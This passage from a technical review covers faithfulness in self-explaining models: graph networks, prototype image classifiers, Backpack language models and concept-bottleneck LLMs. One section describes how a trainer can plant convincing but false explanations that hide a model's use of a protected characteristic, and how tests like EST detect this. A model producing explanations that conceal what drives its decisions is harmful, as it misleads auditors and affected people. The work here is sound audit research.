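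Many of the smaller differences are also unreliable. Each MUTAG test set contained a tenth of the dataset's 188 molecules, so one molecule changes the result by about five percentage points. GISST's Fid− on BBBP had a standard deviation of 0.25 over five runs. The results refute the claim that such networks are faithful by construction, but they don't establish a ranking of the three designs.

Christiansen and colleagues suggest that the explanations of ProtGNN and PIGNN may be faithful to the prototypes but lose accuracy when the networks translate them into atoms and bonds. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) question the prototypes as well. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, they report that masking the prototypes with the highest weights for a class had too little effect on the predictions of ProtGNN and a similar network,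 PGIB. However, they were promoting a competing design, and neither ProtGNN nor PGIB was built to explain whole classes.

### What the training loss rewards

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) worked out what explanations such networks would give if training succeeded perfectly, in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*. They assumed that the extractor highlights each part fully or not at all, that the network's predictions are always correct, and that the classifier would correctly label any graph, including a fragment. Under these assumptions, a network minimises the loss of GISST, GSAT and several related designs exactly when each explanation is a smallest possible subgraph with the same label as the whole graph. They call such a subgraph a trivial explanation.

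This is a good target when the task is to detect a pattern. If the label depends only on whether a molecule contains a nitro group, the trivial explanation for nitrobenzene is the nitro group, and deleting any other atoms cannot change the label. An explanation with this property is called a prime implicant if no part of it is superfluous.

For other tasks, trivial explanations can be uninformative. For example, one classifier might accept any graph with at least one edge, and another only graphs in which every node has an edge. For any graph that both accept, a single edge is a trivial explanation, so the explanations cannot distinguish the two rules. The second classifier rejects a graph of three nodes in which only the first two are connected, because the third has no edge. But it would also reject any of the three nodes taken alone, since a single node has no edge, so the network could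 highlight the first node instead of the third.

Trivial explanations can also get a faithfulness score of zero, because the score is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity. If a graph has ten edges and the first classifier highlights one, deleting that edge leaves nine others, so the prediction stays the same. The necessity score is therefore zero, and so is the overall score. This seems as much a problem with the score as with the explanation, since one edge is enough for the classifier to accept the graph. To get the best possible score, the explanation would have to include the whole graph.

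### Anchor sets

The 2025 proof assumes that the classifier labels a fragment based on its contents. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to find Them*, Azzolin and colleagues show what can happen when the classifier instead learns to treat the fragment as a code. Suppose every graph in a dataset contains the same few nodes, one for each class, which they call an anchor set. Because these nodes appear in every graph, their presence carries no information about the label.

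Their example is an artificial dataset of graphs with red and blue nodes. The label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red ones and 0 otherwise. Every graph also has one green node and one violet node, neither connected to anything. The following network classifies every graph correctly:

e(G) = the green node if red ≥ blue; the violet node if blue > red

g(green) = 0, g(violet) = 1

The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, computes the label, and passes it to the classifier by selecting a green or violet node. The user sees that node as the explanation, although it had nothing to do with the decision. Azzolin and colleagues call this a degenerate explanation.

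They prove that such a network achieves the lowest possible expected loss for five designs, including GSAT and SMGNN (a network similar to GISST). The theorem assumes that an anchor set exists, that the graph fully determines the label, that the extractor gives each node either the highest score or the baseline, and that the extractor must highlight at least one node. For GSAT, the classification loss is zero because every prediction is right. Nodes at the baseline add nothing to the penalty, and each highlighted node adds λ log(1/r), where λ is the weight of the penalty. Since the network highlights only one node, no permitted explanation can have a lower penalty.

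For the red and blue graphs, Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT with r = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, which gives each highlighted node a penalty of 0.12. In a graph with 30 blue and 20 red nodes, highlighting all the nodes that the network has to count would add a penalty of 6.0, compared with 0.12 for highlighting the violet node. The penalty meant to keep explanations short therefore favours the code over the complete evidence.

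The choice of colours is arbitrary. A network that uses green for label 1 and violet for label 0 is equally good, so two perfectly accurate networks can give opposite explanations for the same graph.

Few real datasets have identical nodes in every graph, but Azzolin and colleagues extend the result to small subgraphs that need not appear in every graph. The extractor only has to be able to divide these subgraphs among the classes so that every graph contains one assigned to its own class. If the subgraphs are no larger than the real evidence, the loss is no higher when the extractor uses them as a code than when it highlights that evidence. Both theorems show that degenerate solutions exist, but not that training finds them.

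### Planting a misleading explanation

A company that controls the training of its own network could use such a code deliberately, for instance to hide its use of a protected characteristic. Azzolin and colleagues tested this with GSAT, SMGNN and DIR, which highlights a fixed share of the nodes. Besides the red and blue graphs, they used molecules labelled for mutagenicity, handwritten digits represented as graphs of small image patches, and short texts labelled for sentiment. They modified the texts so that each had exactly one comma and one full stop. As explanations, they planted these punctuation marks for the texts, background patches for the digits, and hydrogen or carbon atoms for the molecules.

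In 11 of the 12 combinations, the explanations matched the planted ones with an F1 score of at least 92%. The exception was SMGNN on the texts, which scored 59.2% on test texts that differed systematically from the training texts and 96.5% on texts similar to the training data.

The manipulation lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. On the digits, it raised SMGNN's accuracy from 89.9% to 95.3% and DIR's from 41.8% to 94.7%. Azzolin and colleagues suggest that encoding the label may make training easier. The comparison cannot show whether they are right, because the manipulated networks could also train for much longer and without the usual penalties on their explanations.

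In another experiment, Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT and SMGNN to give convincing but misleading explanations. They coloured two corners of each digit image according to its class, with the colour standing for a protected characteristic, and trained the models to highlight only the digit and its immediate surroundings. Both did so almost perfectly. But when the researchers swapped the corner colours for those of another class, SMGNN's accuracy fell from 100% to 0.1% and GSAT's from 99.9% to 3.4%. A user would have seen the expected explanation, with no sign that the colours mattered. Agreement with human-marked evidence therefore does not protect against this kind of manipulation.

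### Which tests reject planted explanations

Because Azzolin and colleagues knew the planted explanations were false, they could use them to check the faithfulness tests. An explanation failed a sufficiency test if altering the rest of the graph changed the prediction, and it failed a necessity test if altering the explanation left the prediction unchanged. Tests that use random alterations made 50 attempts per graph.

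Their own measure, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), is

EST(R, G) = max d(g(e(G)), g(e(G′))), over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

Here R is the explanation and d measures the difference between two outputs. EST keeps the explanation, deletes any combination of other nodes and edges, and runs the result through both the extractor and the classifier. It uses the largest change in output because an average over many harmless alterations could hide a revealing one. Checking every G′ would take too long, so EST tries a random sample.

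The table gives the percentage of explanations that each test rejected, as a range over the three networks. In the first four columns every explanation is false, so higher is better. For the last column, Azzolin and colleagues trained networks on the red and blue graphs and the digits to highlight all the evidence needed for the label, so lower is better.

| Test | Red and blue | Digits | Molecules | Texts | Sufficient explanations |
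|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation (Fid−) | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 | 1–22 |
| Delete the explanation (Fid+) | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 | not tested |
| Replace the rest with part of another graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 | 35–93 |
| Delete random edges from the rest | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 | 0–15 |
| Perturb the relevance scores | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 | 7–93 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 | 1–7 |

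EST is the best test overall. Replacing the rest of the graph seems to work very well on digits and molecules, but it rejects many explanations it should accept.

The red and blue graphs show why the older tests fail. The label depends on how many nodes there are of each colour, so deleting edges does not change it. Fid− fails for a different reason. If only the green node remains, there are zero red and zero blue nodes. Red ≥ blue still holds, so the extractor selects green again, and every green explanation passes.

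Necessity tests such as Fid+ cannot solve the problem, because the classifier does depend on the green or violet node, so deleting that node changes the output.

EST can expose the code by deleting blue nodes from a graph with a violet explanation until they no longer outnumber the red ones. The extractor then switches to green and the prediction changes. But in a graph with 60 blue and 20 red nodes, a random half of the nodes will almost always contain more blue than red, so 50 random attempts are likely to miss the code. This may be why EST rejected only about half of these explanations. For GSAT, more attempts raised the rejection rate to about 65%. A search that deliberately deleted nodes of the more common colour should expose the code much more often.

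EST can also reject a faithful explanation when an altered graph is unlike anything in the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider trusting an unfaithful explanation worse than rejecting a faithful one. That is reasonable for an audit, provided a rejection isn't treated as proof of encoding. EST also cannot detect explanations that contain too much, and an explanation that highlights the whole graph always passes.

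### Degenerate explanations without manipulation

Azzolin and colleagues then trained the three designs with their normal losses. The table shows average accuracy and EST rejection rates, both in per cent, for the networks that learned their task. The last column describes examples from one training run of each network, except for GSAT on the texts, where all runs gave the same result.

| Data | Network | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | What the explanations highlighted |
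|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | about one red or one blue node |
| Red and blue | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | the violet node for label 0, about one blue node for label 1 |
| Red and blue | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | the green and violet nodes for label 0, nothing for label 1 |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | the digit and some background |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | background |
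| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | mostly common atoms such as carbon |
| Molecules | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | mostly common atoms such as carbon |
| Texts | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | the whole text |
| Texts | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | commas, full stops and common function words |
| Texts | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | emotional words |

Some of these explanations are close to the planted ones, even though nobody trained the networks to produce them. SMGNN's explanations for the digits are especially striking, because background patches alone could hardly be enough for an accuracy of 86.8%. In the SMGNN run described for the red and blue graphs, every explanation for label 0 passed Fid−, but 99% of them failed EST.

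The networks were atypical in some respects, however, because Azzolin and colleagues chose settings that encouraged short explanations. For DIR, they reduced the share of highlighted nodes from 50% to 1% on the red and blue graphs and from 60% to 10% on the texts. A network allowed to highlight only 1% of the nodes cannot show the evidence for comparing two large groups, so it has to either encode the answer or lose accuracy.

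A high rejection rate does not always mean that the explanation is degenerate. GSAT's single red or blue node is real evidence, but it omits most of what the network has to count. For the molecules, nobody knows exactly which atoms the network should use, and Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations are hard to judge by eye. The evidence for degenerate explanations is therefore strongest for the artificial graphs, the digits and DIR's punctuation marks. SMGNN, however, gave sensible explanations for the texts with no special safeguard.

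### Repairs that reduce variation

Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, study why a network's explanation can change when it is given back to the network. If the explanation contains the evidence behind the prediction, the network should produce the same explanation again. Earlier work by Tai found that this often fails and tried training networks to be more self-consistent. On Ba2Motif, the edges whose scores change in the second pass are mainly outside the pattern that determines the label.

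Tai and colleagues attribute the changes to the way GNNs combine information from neighbours. In the second pass, each edge stays in the graph but is weighted by its first score. This changes the vectors of the surrounding nodes, which the network uses to calculate the new scores. The researchers suggest that some edges keep their scores because the network has learned a signal for or against them, while the scores of edges without such a signal depend on their surroundings.

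Their correction, Self-Denoising, lowers the score of every edge that changed. If m is the first score and Δ is the size of the change, the new score is

max(0, (1 − ηΔ)m)

where η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge that goes from 0.9 to 0.4 gets a corrected score of 0.45, while an edge that stays at 0.8 keeps its score and moves ahead of it. The method needs no retraining and adds about 4% to 6% to the computation. Tai and colleagues report that it consistently improved the quality of explanations, and that it complements Explanation Ensemble, an earlier correction method.

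Self-Denoising removes unstable parts of an explanation, but a degenerate explanation can be stable. Suppose the second pass multiplies all the red and blue nodes by the same baseline score. The blue nodes still outnumber the red ones, so the extractor highlights the violet node again with the same score, and Self-Denoising keeps it. Averaging over several networks would not help either. If half of them used the opposite colour code, the average would highlight both the green and the violet node and still leave out the red and blue ones.

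Azzolin and colleagues make a similar point about deliberate attacks. An attacker can change the green-and-violet network's explanation only by changing which colour is more common, which also changes the true label. The explanation is therefore as robust to such attacks as it can be.

Both problems can depend on how strongly training penalises long explanations. According to Azzolin and colleagues, earlier work by Tai and colleagues showed that networks include redundant parts when the penalty is too weak, while their own results show that a strong penalty can produce codes. Tai and colleagues also found that when they raised SMGNN's penalty on Ba2Motif, the scores of important edges came to depend more on their surroundings, and at the strongest setting accuracy fell from about 95% to 81%. Adjusting the penalty can therefore replace one problem with the other, and no single setting is likely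 to suit every dataset.

### Repairs aimed at degenerate explanations

The remedies for text selectors do not transfer easily to graphs. REAL-X, for example, depends on training with random subsets of the input. Azzolin and colleagues note that randomly deleting nodes from a red and blue graph can change which colour is more common, so the label given to the predictor would often be wrong for the remaining graph. Another proposal is to have the extractor and the classifier share an encoder. GSAT already does this, but its explanations on the red and blue graphs still omitted most of the evidence.

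A more direct approach would be to train the whole network to keep its prediction when the rest of the graph changes, which is the property EST tests. This would rule out the green-and-violet code, because the extractor could no longer rely on nodes it does not show. Azzolin and colleagues expect such training to produce non-degenerate explanations, but they leave the comparison of training methods to future work.

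Faithful explanations may become very large. In a graph with 30 blue and 20 red nodes, the smallest subgraph that guarantees the label, whatever else is deleted, consists of 21 blue nodes. A reader would have to work out the rule from those 21 nodes.

The dual-channel network that Azzolin and colleagues proposed in 2025 avoids this because its explanations don't all have to be subgraphs. One channel is an ordinary self-explaining GNN, the other is a simple linear model that adds up the features of all nodes, and a small network learns how much to use each. On a dataset of red and blue nodes, the dual-channel networks relied on the linear model, whose weights revealed the rule that one colour must outnumber the other. Removing the linear channel cut accuracy from 100% to 50%, while removing the subgraph channel barely changed it.

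On another artificial dataset, the label depended on having at least two red nodes and a ring. The networks used the linear channel for the red nodes and the subgraph channel for the ring, and removing either channel reduced accuracy to between 50% and 60%. On real datasets, the networks were about as accurate as ordinary self-explaining GNNs. The dual-channel version of SMGNN generalized better than the ordinary version to unfamiliar graphs on these two artificial datasets, but on one test of a third dataset its accuracy was 43%, compared with 62% for the ordinary version.

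This fix removes one reason for encoding, because the extractor no longer has to express a count as a subgraph. Encoding can still occur in the subgraph channel, whose loss is unchanged. On the mutagenicity data, all the dual-channel networks relied only on the subgraph channel, so their explanations need the same tests as those of any other self-explaining GNN.

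## Prototype networks and the image patches they display

Prototype-based image networks have to translate a match with a prototype into pixels, just as prototype-based graph networks have to translate it into atoms and bonds. *This Looks Like That* by Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet identifies bird species and supports each prediction by showing patches of the new photograph next to similar patches from training photographs.

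### From photograph to class score

ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary convolutional network, which turns a photograph 224 pixels wide and high into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors. It also learns prototypes, which are vectors of the same length, ten for each of 200 species. The similarity between a cell's vector z and a prototype p is

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where d² = ‖z − p‖²

and ε is a small constant that keeps the similarity finite when the two vectors are equal. Comparing a prototype with all 49 cells gives a similarity map. The network keeps only the highest value in each map, multiplies it by a weight for each class, and adds up the results.

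The table shows an invented example for the red-bellied woodpecker class, with ε = 0.0001.

| Prototype | d² at the closest cell | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied woodpecker, head | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1 | 4.61 |
| Red-bellied woodpecker, wing | 0.1 | 2.40 | 1 | 2.40 |
| Another species, head | 1 | 0.69 | −0.5 | −0.35 |
| Class score | | | | 6.66 |

The weights are 1 and −0.5 at the start of training. A final training stage pushes the negative weights towards zero, so the network relies less on evidence against other species. The weights are the same for every image, as in Q-SENN.

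Two extra loss terms pull some cell of each training image towards a prototype of the right class and push all its cells away from the prototypes of other classes. Training then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from a training image of its class, so the network can display the one cell of the one photograph that each prototype came from. On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of the corresponding ordinary network.

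### Where the display goes wrong

To show where a match is, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 × 7 map to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest box around the 5% of pixels with the highest values. In effect, each cell stands for a square 32 pixels wide. But the vector in a cell can depend on a much larger area, called its receptive field. In VGG-19, one of the networks that Chen and colleagues used, sixteen convolutions and five pooling layers each widen this area, and together they give

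1 + 2 × (2×1 + 2×2 + 4×4 + 4×8 + 4×16) + (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) = 268 pixels

This receptive field is wider than the photograph, so the cell in the middle of the grid can respond to every pixel. The similarity of 4.61 is the number the network used, but the box may not contain the pixels that produced it. The training patch shown next to the box has the same problem, because ProtoPNet locates it in the same way.

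### Similar to the network, different to the eye

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether patches that the network treats as similar also look similar to people. They trained three ProtoPNets on the CUB bird photographs and used projected gradient descent to alter small areas of test images, changing no pixel by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph but matched the stomach after the change, with a higher similarity. The network still identified the species correctly. This attack changed where in the image the prototype matched, whereas the earlier attack on PrototypeDL changed which prototype was nearest.

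In their other experiment, which needed no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training images of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files and left the other 100 species unchanged. They then took test images of the compressed species and measured the similarity to the best-matching prototype with and without compression. The two versions look almost the same to a person, but the similarity dropped sharply without compression, and accuracy fell too. The network had evidently learned to use compression artefacts to identify the species. A user shown two matching heads would have no reason to suspect that compression had affected the match.

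The published examples do not show how often a match can be moved. The JPEG result is a more practical concern, because hospitals or websites that supply different classes of images may well use different file settings. Hoffmann and colleagues report that training on attacked images and more varied data made the similarities more robust but reduced accuracy somewhat.

### Deleting the displayed pixels

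Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, tested the boxes directly in ProtoPNet and in ProtoTree, a decision tree that compares the image with one prototype at each branch. They blacked out the pixels that a display method ranked highest, up to 2% of the image, and measured how much of the similarity remained at the matched cell. The 2% limit is natural because one cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers about that much of the image.

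They compared the usual enlarged map with two post-hoc methods that trace the similarity back through the network to the pixels. SmoothGrads averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) passes the score back layer by layer. The table gives the average share of the similarity that remained for patches of test images after the pixels each method identified were removed. A lower share is better because it means the method found pixels that contributed to the similarity.

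| Network and data | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

All four rows are for networks built on ResNet-50. For ProtoTree on birds, blacking out the area it displayed removed only 5% of the similarity on average, little more than random deletion did. ProtoPNet's boxes did much better on cropped birds, but there the bird fills most of the picture, so a box is likely to cover part of it. Deleting scattered random pixels had little effect, so PRP's advantage over boxes probably doesn't come just from blacking out pixels that may be more scattered.

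Showing a patch in the wrong place can also suggest a flaw that the network does not have. With the enlarged map, 51.9% of ProtoTree's test patches on CUB lay almost entirely on the background, which would suggest that the network was comparing backgrounds instead of birds. With PRP, only 0.5% did. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), a longer version of the paper, cites earlier work in which ProtoPNet's imprecise display had the opposite effect and hid a network's reliance on an irrelevant mark in the images.

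In practice, the similarity depended mostly on only part of the receptive field. When Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted pixels in the order given by PRP, deleting less than 2% of the image removed 80% of the similarity for ProtoPNet with ResNet-50. The same reduction took about 7% for ProtoTree and for ProtoPNet with VGG-19. Most of the evidence is therefore local, but a fixed 32-pixel square is the wrong size for some networks and often in the wrong place.

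### Can people judge the matches?

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 50 participants each to test whether explanations help people recognise wrong predictions. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the right one. The species names were hidden so participants could not rely on their own knowledge. The table gives results for CUB, in per cent. The last column covers images the network classified correctly, and guessing would give 25%.

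| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right choice out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |

BagNet, another built-in design, adds up evidence from small image regions, while Grad-CAM is post-hoc. Of the four methods, ProtoPNet's explanations were the best at exposing errors, yet participants still accepted more than half of its wrong predictions. They did better with Grad-CAM than with ProtoPNet when choosing among four classes. Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. Their ratings barely correlated with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06), and Kim and colleagues found no significant agreement for ProtoPNet.

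Even so, participants valued the explanations. On average, a network without explanations had to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses. This is concerning because the explanations gave them only limited help in finding errors.

Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations, however, because pilot studies had shown that the full ones were too complicated. They left out most of ProtoPNet's numbers. Participants choosing among four classes with ProtoTree saw the network's earlier decisions and made only the last two themselves. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that hiding the similarity values and sorting the prototypes by class does not reflect how such networks classify images, and that people give unreliable answers when asked to rate vague criteria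 on a fine scale. These objections weaken the comparison between methods more than the finding about similarity, because adding a similarity value will not make patches look more alike to people who do not see the likeness the network measures.

### Repairing the location

The simplest repair is to display the patches with a better method, without changing the network. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) uses PRP because enlarging the map assumes that features stay in place as they pass through the network. But PRP is a post-hoc method, so the built-in explanation needs a second explanation to interpret it, as C-SENN's concepts do.

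Other repairs change the network. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) calculates exactly which pixels each cell can depend on and limits the size of that area. This guarantees that no pixel outside the area can affect the cell's similarity. The size is hard to choose because a small area may not contain a recognisable part of a bird, and a large one gives the user little information.

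*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) instead proposes changing how the network is trained. Each image passes through the network twice, the second time with everything outside one prototype's matched region masked. The network is trained to produce nearly the same similarity map both times. This makes the displayed region more likely to be sufficient, but does not guarantee that it will be for a new image.

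Accurate locations can also reveal that several prototypes match the same part of an object. According to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), prototypes tend to gather on the single most distinctive region, and the usual penalties against this are too weak to overcome the reward for accurate classification. Ten matches may therefore all show the same evidence. The paper argues for a strict geometric constraint on the prototypes instead of penalties.

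### How many prototypes settle a prediction

ProtoPNet normally displays a fixed number of prototypes, such as the ten with the highest similarities. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, asked how many it would have to show before no other class could win. Their example has two penguin species and five prototypes:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
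|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The scores are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. An explanation with one prototype would show the royal beak, which has a similarity of 8. But if the two emperor prototypes had similarities of 6 and 7, the royal beak would still be the best match, and emperor would win 137 to 115.

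Adding the emperor neck patch to the explanation is enough to guarantee the royal prediction. The explanation lists prototypes in order of similarity, so the user knows that the other three have similarities of at most 3. In the worst case for royal, the emperor beak and the black back are at 3 and the royal crests are at 0, and royal still scores higher, 95 to 81. The explanation needs a prototype that counts against the prediction, because its low similarity limits how strong the opposing evidence can be.

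Soria and colleagues added prototypes in this way until the prediction was certain. Their networks started with ten prototypes per class.

| Dataset | Prototypes in the network | Needed for correct predictions | Needed for wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 8.8 | none in the sample |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pet | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
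| CUB | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

A list of ten is therefore almost enough for correctly classified cars, but far too short for birds. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the usual ProtoPNet explanations are misleading. This is somewhat stronger than the calculation supports, because the calculation lets the unlisted similarities take any values up to the limit, including combinations that no photograph could produce. An explanation that fails this test does not guarantee the prediction, but there may be no real image that fits the explanation and gets a different prediction.

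Geometry can rule out some of the impossible combinations. If a cell's vector is at a distance of 0.1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at a distance of 1 from another, the cell's vector must be between 0.9 and 1.1 from the other prototype. With ε = 0.0001, its similarity to that prototype must then lie between 0.60 and 0.80. On CIFAR-10, where the grid had only one cell, this reduced the average explanation for correct predictions from 36.9 items to 6.6. On CUB, with 49 cells, explanations still needed 671 pairs of cells and prototypes for correct predictions and all 98,000 possible pairs for wrong ones. Such an explanation is too long to read, but its length might be a sign that the prediction is unreliable.

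Many newer prototype networks compare the angles between vectors instead of their distances. *Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) derives corresponding limits for these networks. For vectors of length 1, if a cell has cosine similarity a with one prototype, and that prototype has cosine similarity b with a second, the cell's similarity to the second prototype lies within √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²) of ab.

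All these guarantees start from the vectors in the grid and don't cover how the pixels produced them. The proof would hold even if part of the royal beak's similarity of 8 came from JPEG artefacts.

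## Language models that report concepts or reasons for their outputs

A language model that writes text chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Some language models with built-in explanations compute each prediction from scores for concepts or word senses, much as SENN does. Others write out reasons for their answers in ordinary language, usually because someone asked for them.

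### Backpack models and fixed word senses

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave every word in the vocabulary 16 vectors, called senses, which stay the same in every text. Write cₗ(xⱼ) for sense ℓ of the jth word and e_w for the vector of a possible next word w. The score of w is then

score(w) = Σⱼ Σₗ αⱼₗ · e_wᵀcₗ(xⱼ)

A transformer computes the non-negative weights αⱼₗ from the whole text. These weights are the relevance scores, and each term of the sum is a contribution. The model learns the senses without labels, and they do not match dictionary meanings. One sense of "science" makes words like "fiction" and "denial" more likely, another does the same for "replication" and "citation", and a third for "settled".

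Each sense belongs to a single word, unlike the vectors that attention adds up in a transformer's later layers. The sense pushes the prediction in the same direction wherever that word occurs.

Suppose one sense of "nurse" gives "she" a score 2 higher than "he" before weighting, and the sense's weight is 0.5 in one text and 0.1 in another. Removing the sense lowers the difference between the two words' scores by exactly 1.0 in the first text and 0.2 in the second, which divides the ratio of their probabilities by 2.7 and 1.2 respectively. The weights stay the same because the transformer computes them from the word's ordinary vector, which the edit does not change. In the tissue classifier, by contrast, removing a finding also changed the relevance of another.

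Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many profession nouns in a Backpack language model carried a gender stereotype. They used prompts such as "My CEO said that" and measured how many times more likely one pronoun was than the other. The average ratio was 4.34, and it fell to 2.88 when they removed sense 10 and to 2.16 when they tuned the amount of removal for each profession. In a comparable transformer, removing a gender direction from the profession's word vector only lowered the ratio from 7.02 to 6.72. The edit worked better in the Backpack, but more than half of the excess over a ratio of 1 remained after they removed sense 10, so that sense is not the only source of the bias.

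The guarantee covers only edits to the senses, not edits to the text. Replacing "nurse" with "CEO" makes the transformer recompute the weights of all the other words. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the transformer could also handle negation by detecting it and shifting the weights. The explanation would then show the shifted weights but not what caused the shift. As in SENN, most of the network computes the weights. The transformer has 124 million of the largest Backpack's 170 million parameters.

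This Backpack predicted ordinary web text as well as a transformer with 124 million parameters, but it scored 76.3% on a test of English grammar, compared with the transformer's 81.9%. Hewitt and colleagues did not train larger versions. They answer the question of whether Backpacks are inherently interpretable with "No, but we believe no architecture is."

### Concepts with names

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) started with named concepts. To build a text classifier, they asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class, such as "Overpriced" for negative reviews. A separate model then scored how similar each training text was to each concept. They trained a language model to reproduce these scores, set negative scores to zero, and added a final layer that multiplies each score by a fixed weight for each class.

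With 208 to 476 concepts, the classifiers came within about half a percentage point of the accuracy of an ordinary fine-tuned model on all four datasets, and were slightly more accurate on two. *Concept Layers* (2025) notes that the design depends on an external language model to supply the concepts and is specific to one task.

Users can edit the scores. When Sun and colleagues switched off the "Overpriced" score in a classifier of Yelp reviews, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. This proves that those predictions depended on the score, but not that the score measures complaints about price. Sun and colleagues had another language model read the reviews, and it found such complaints in 2,162 of them, or 79%. This is evidence that the score does measure them, but its strength depends on how common such complaints are among all negative reviews. The other 564 reviews may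 have had a high score for some other reason.

Sun and colleagues also asked paid workers to rate how well each concept's name fitted the texts that scored highest on it. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for a classifier based on earlier designs. The researchers call this a test of faithfulness, but it checks only the clearest examples of each concept. Even if the name fits those texts, the score can still carry other information.

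### How a score can carry more than its name

This problem is called leakage. In an invented classifier of restaurant reviews, the true label depends only on the food. The network reports two concepts, "overpriced" and "good value", and counts each as present if its score is above 0.5. It calls a review negative when

10 × overpriced + 10 × good value − 10 > 0

| Price, according to the review | Food | "Overpriced" | "Good value" | Total | Prediction |
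|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | Bad | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | Negative |
| Too high | Good | 0.8 | 0.1 | −1 | Positive |
| Fair | Bad | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | Negative |
| Fair | Good | 0.1 | 0.8 | −1 | Positive |

Both concepts are correct for every review, so concept accuracy would be 100%. But the two scores add up to 1.1 when the food is bad and 0.9 when it is good, and the final layer uses only this sum. For the first review, the explanation attributes 9 points to "overpriced" and 2 to "good value". Setting "overpriced" to zero lowers the total from 1 to −8 and makes the prediction positive, as the explanation implies. Yet the price has no effect on the prediction. If the reviewer had found the price fair and the food just as bad, the prediction would still have been negative.

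Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes this leak, because the total is then 0 for every review. Comparing accuracy before and after rounding therefore tests for the leak with little compute. The test can miss a network that switches a doubtful concept on or off depending on the class, which would be similar to encoding in selector networks.

Researchers described leakage in concept bottleneck models well before anyone applied the design to large language models. In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that learned concept scores contain information beyond the named concepts, and that the obvious remedies do not fully prevent this. In the same year, Margeloiu and colleagues used post-hoc heat maps to see which parts of the input affected the scores, and found that they did not correspond to the concepts in any meaningful way.

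One step in Sun and colleagues' method seems likely to encourage leakage. Before training, they set a concept's target score to zero if ChatGPT had proposed the concept for a class other than the text's true class. A negative review that praises the lobster therefore gets a target of zero for "Amazing flavors", a concept typical of positive reviews. They added this step to correct poor similarity scores, and it raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on average. But it also trains the "Amazing flavors" score to reflect the reviewer's overall verdict. The network learned this only partly. In one of their examples, the classifier labeled a review negative that praised the lobster but complained about the price. When they switched off "Overpriced", the prediction became positive because of "Amazing flavors" and "Generous portion sizes".

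### The unnamed channel

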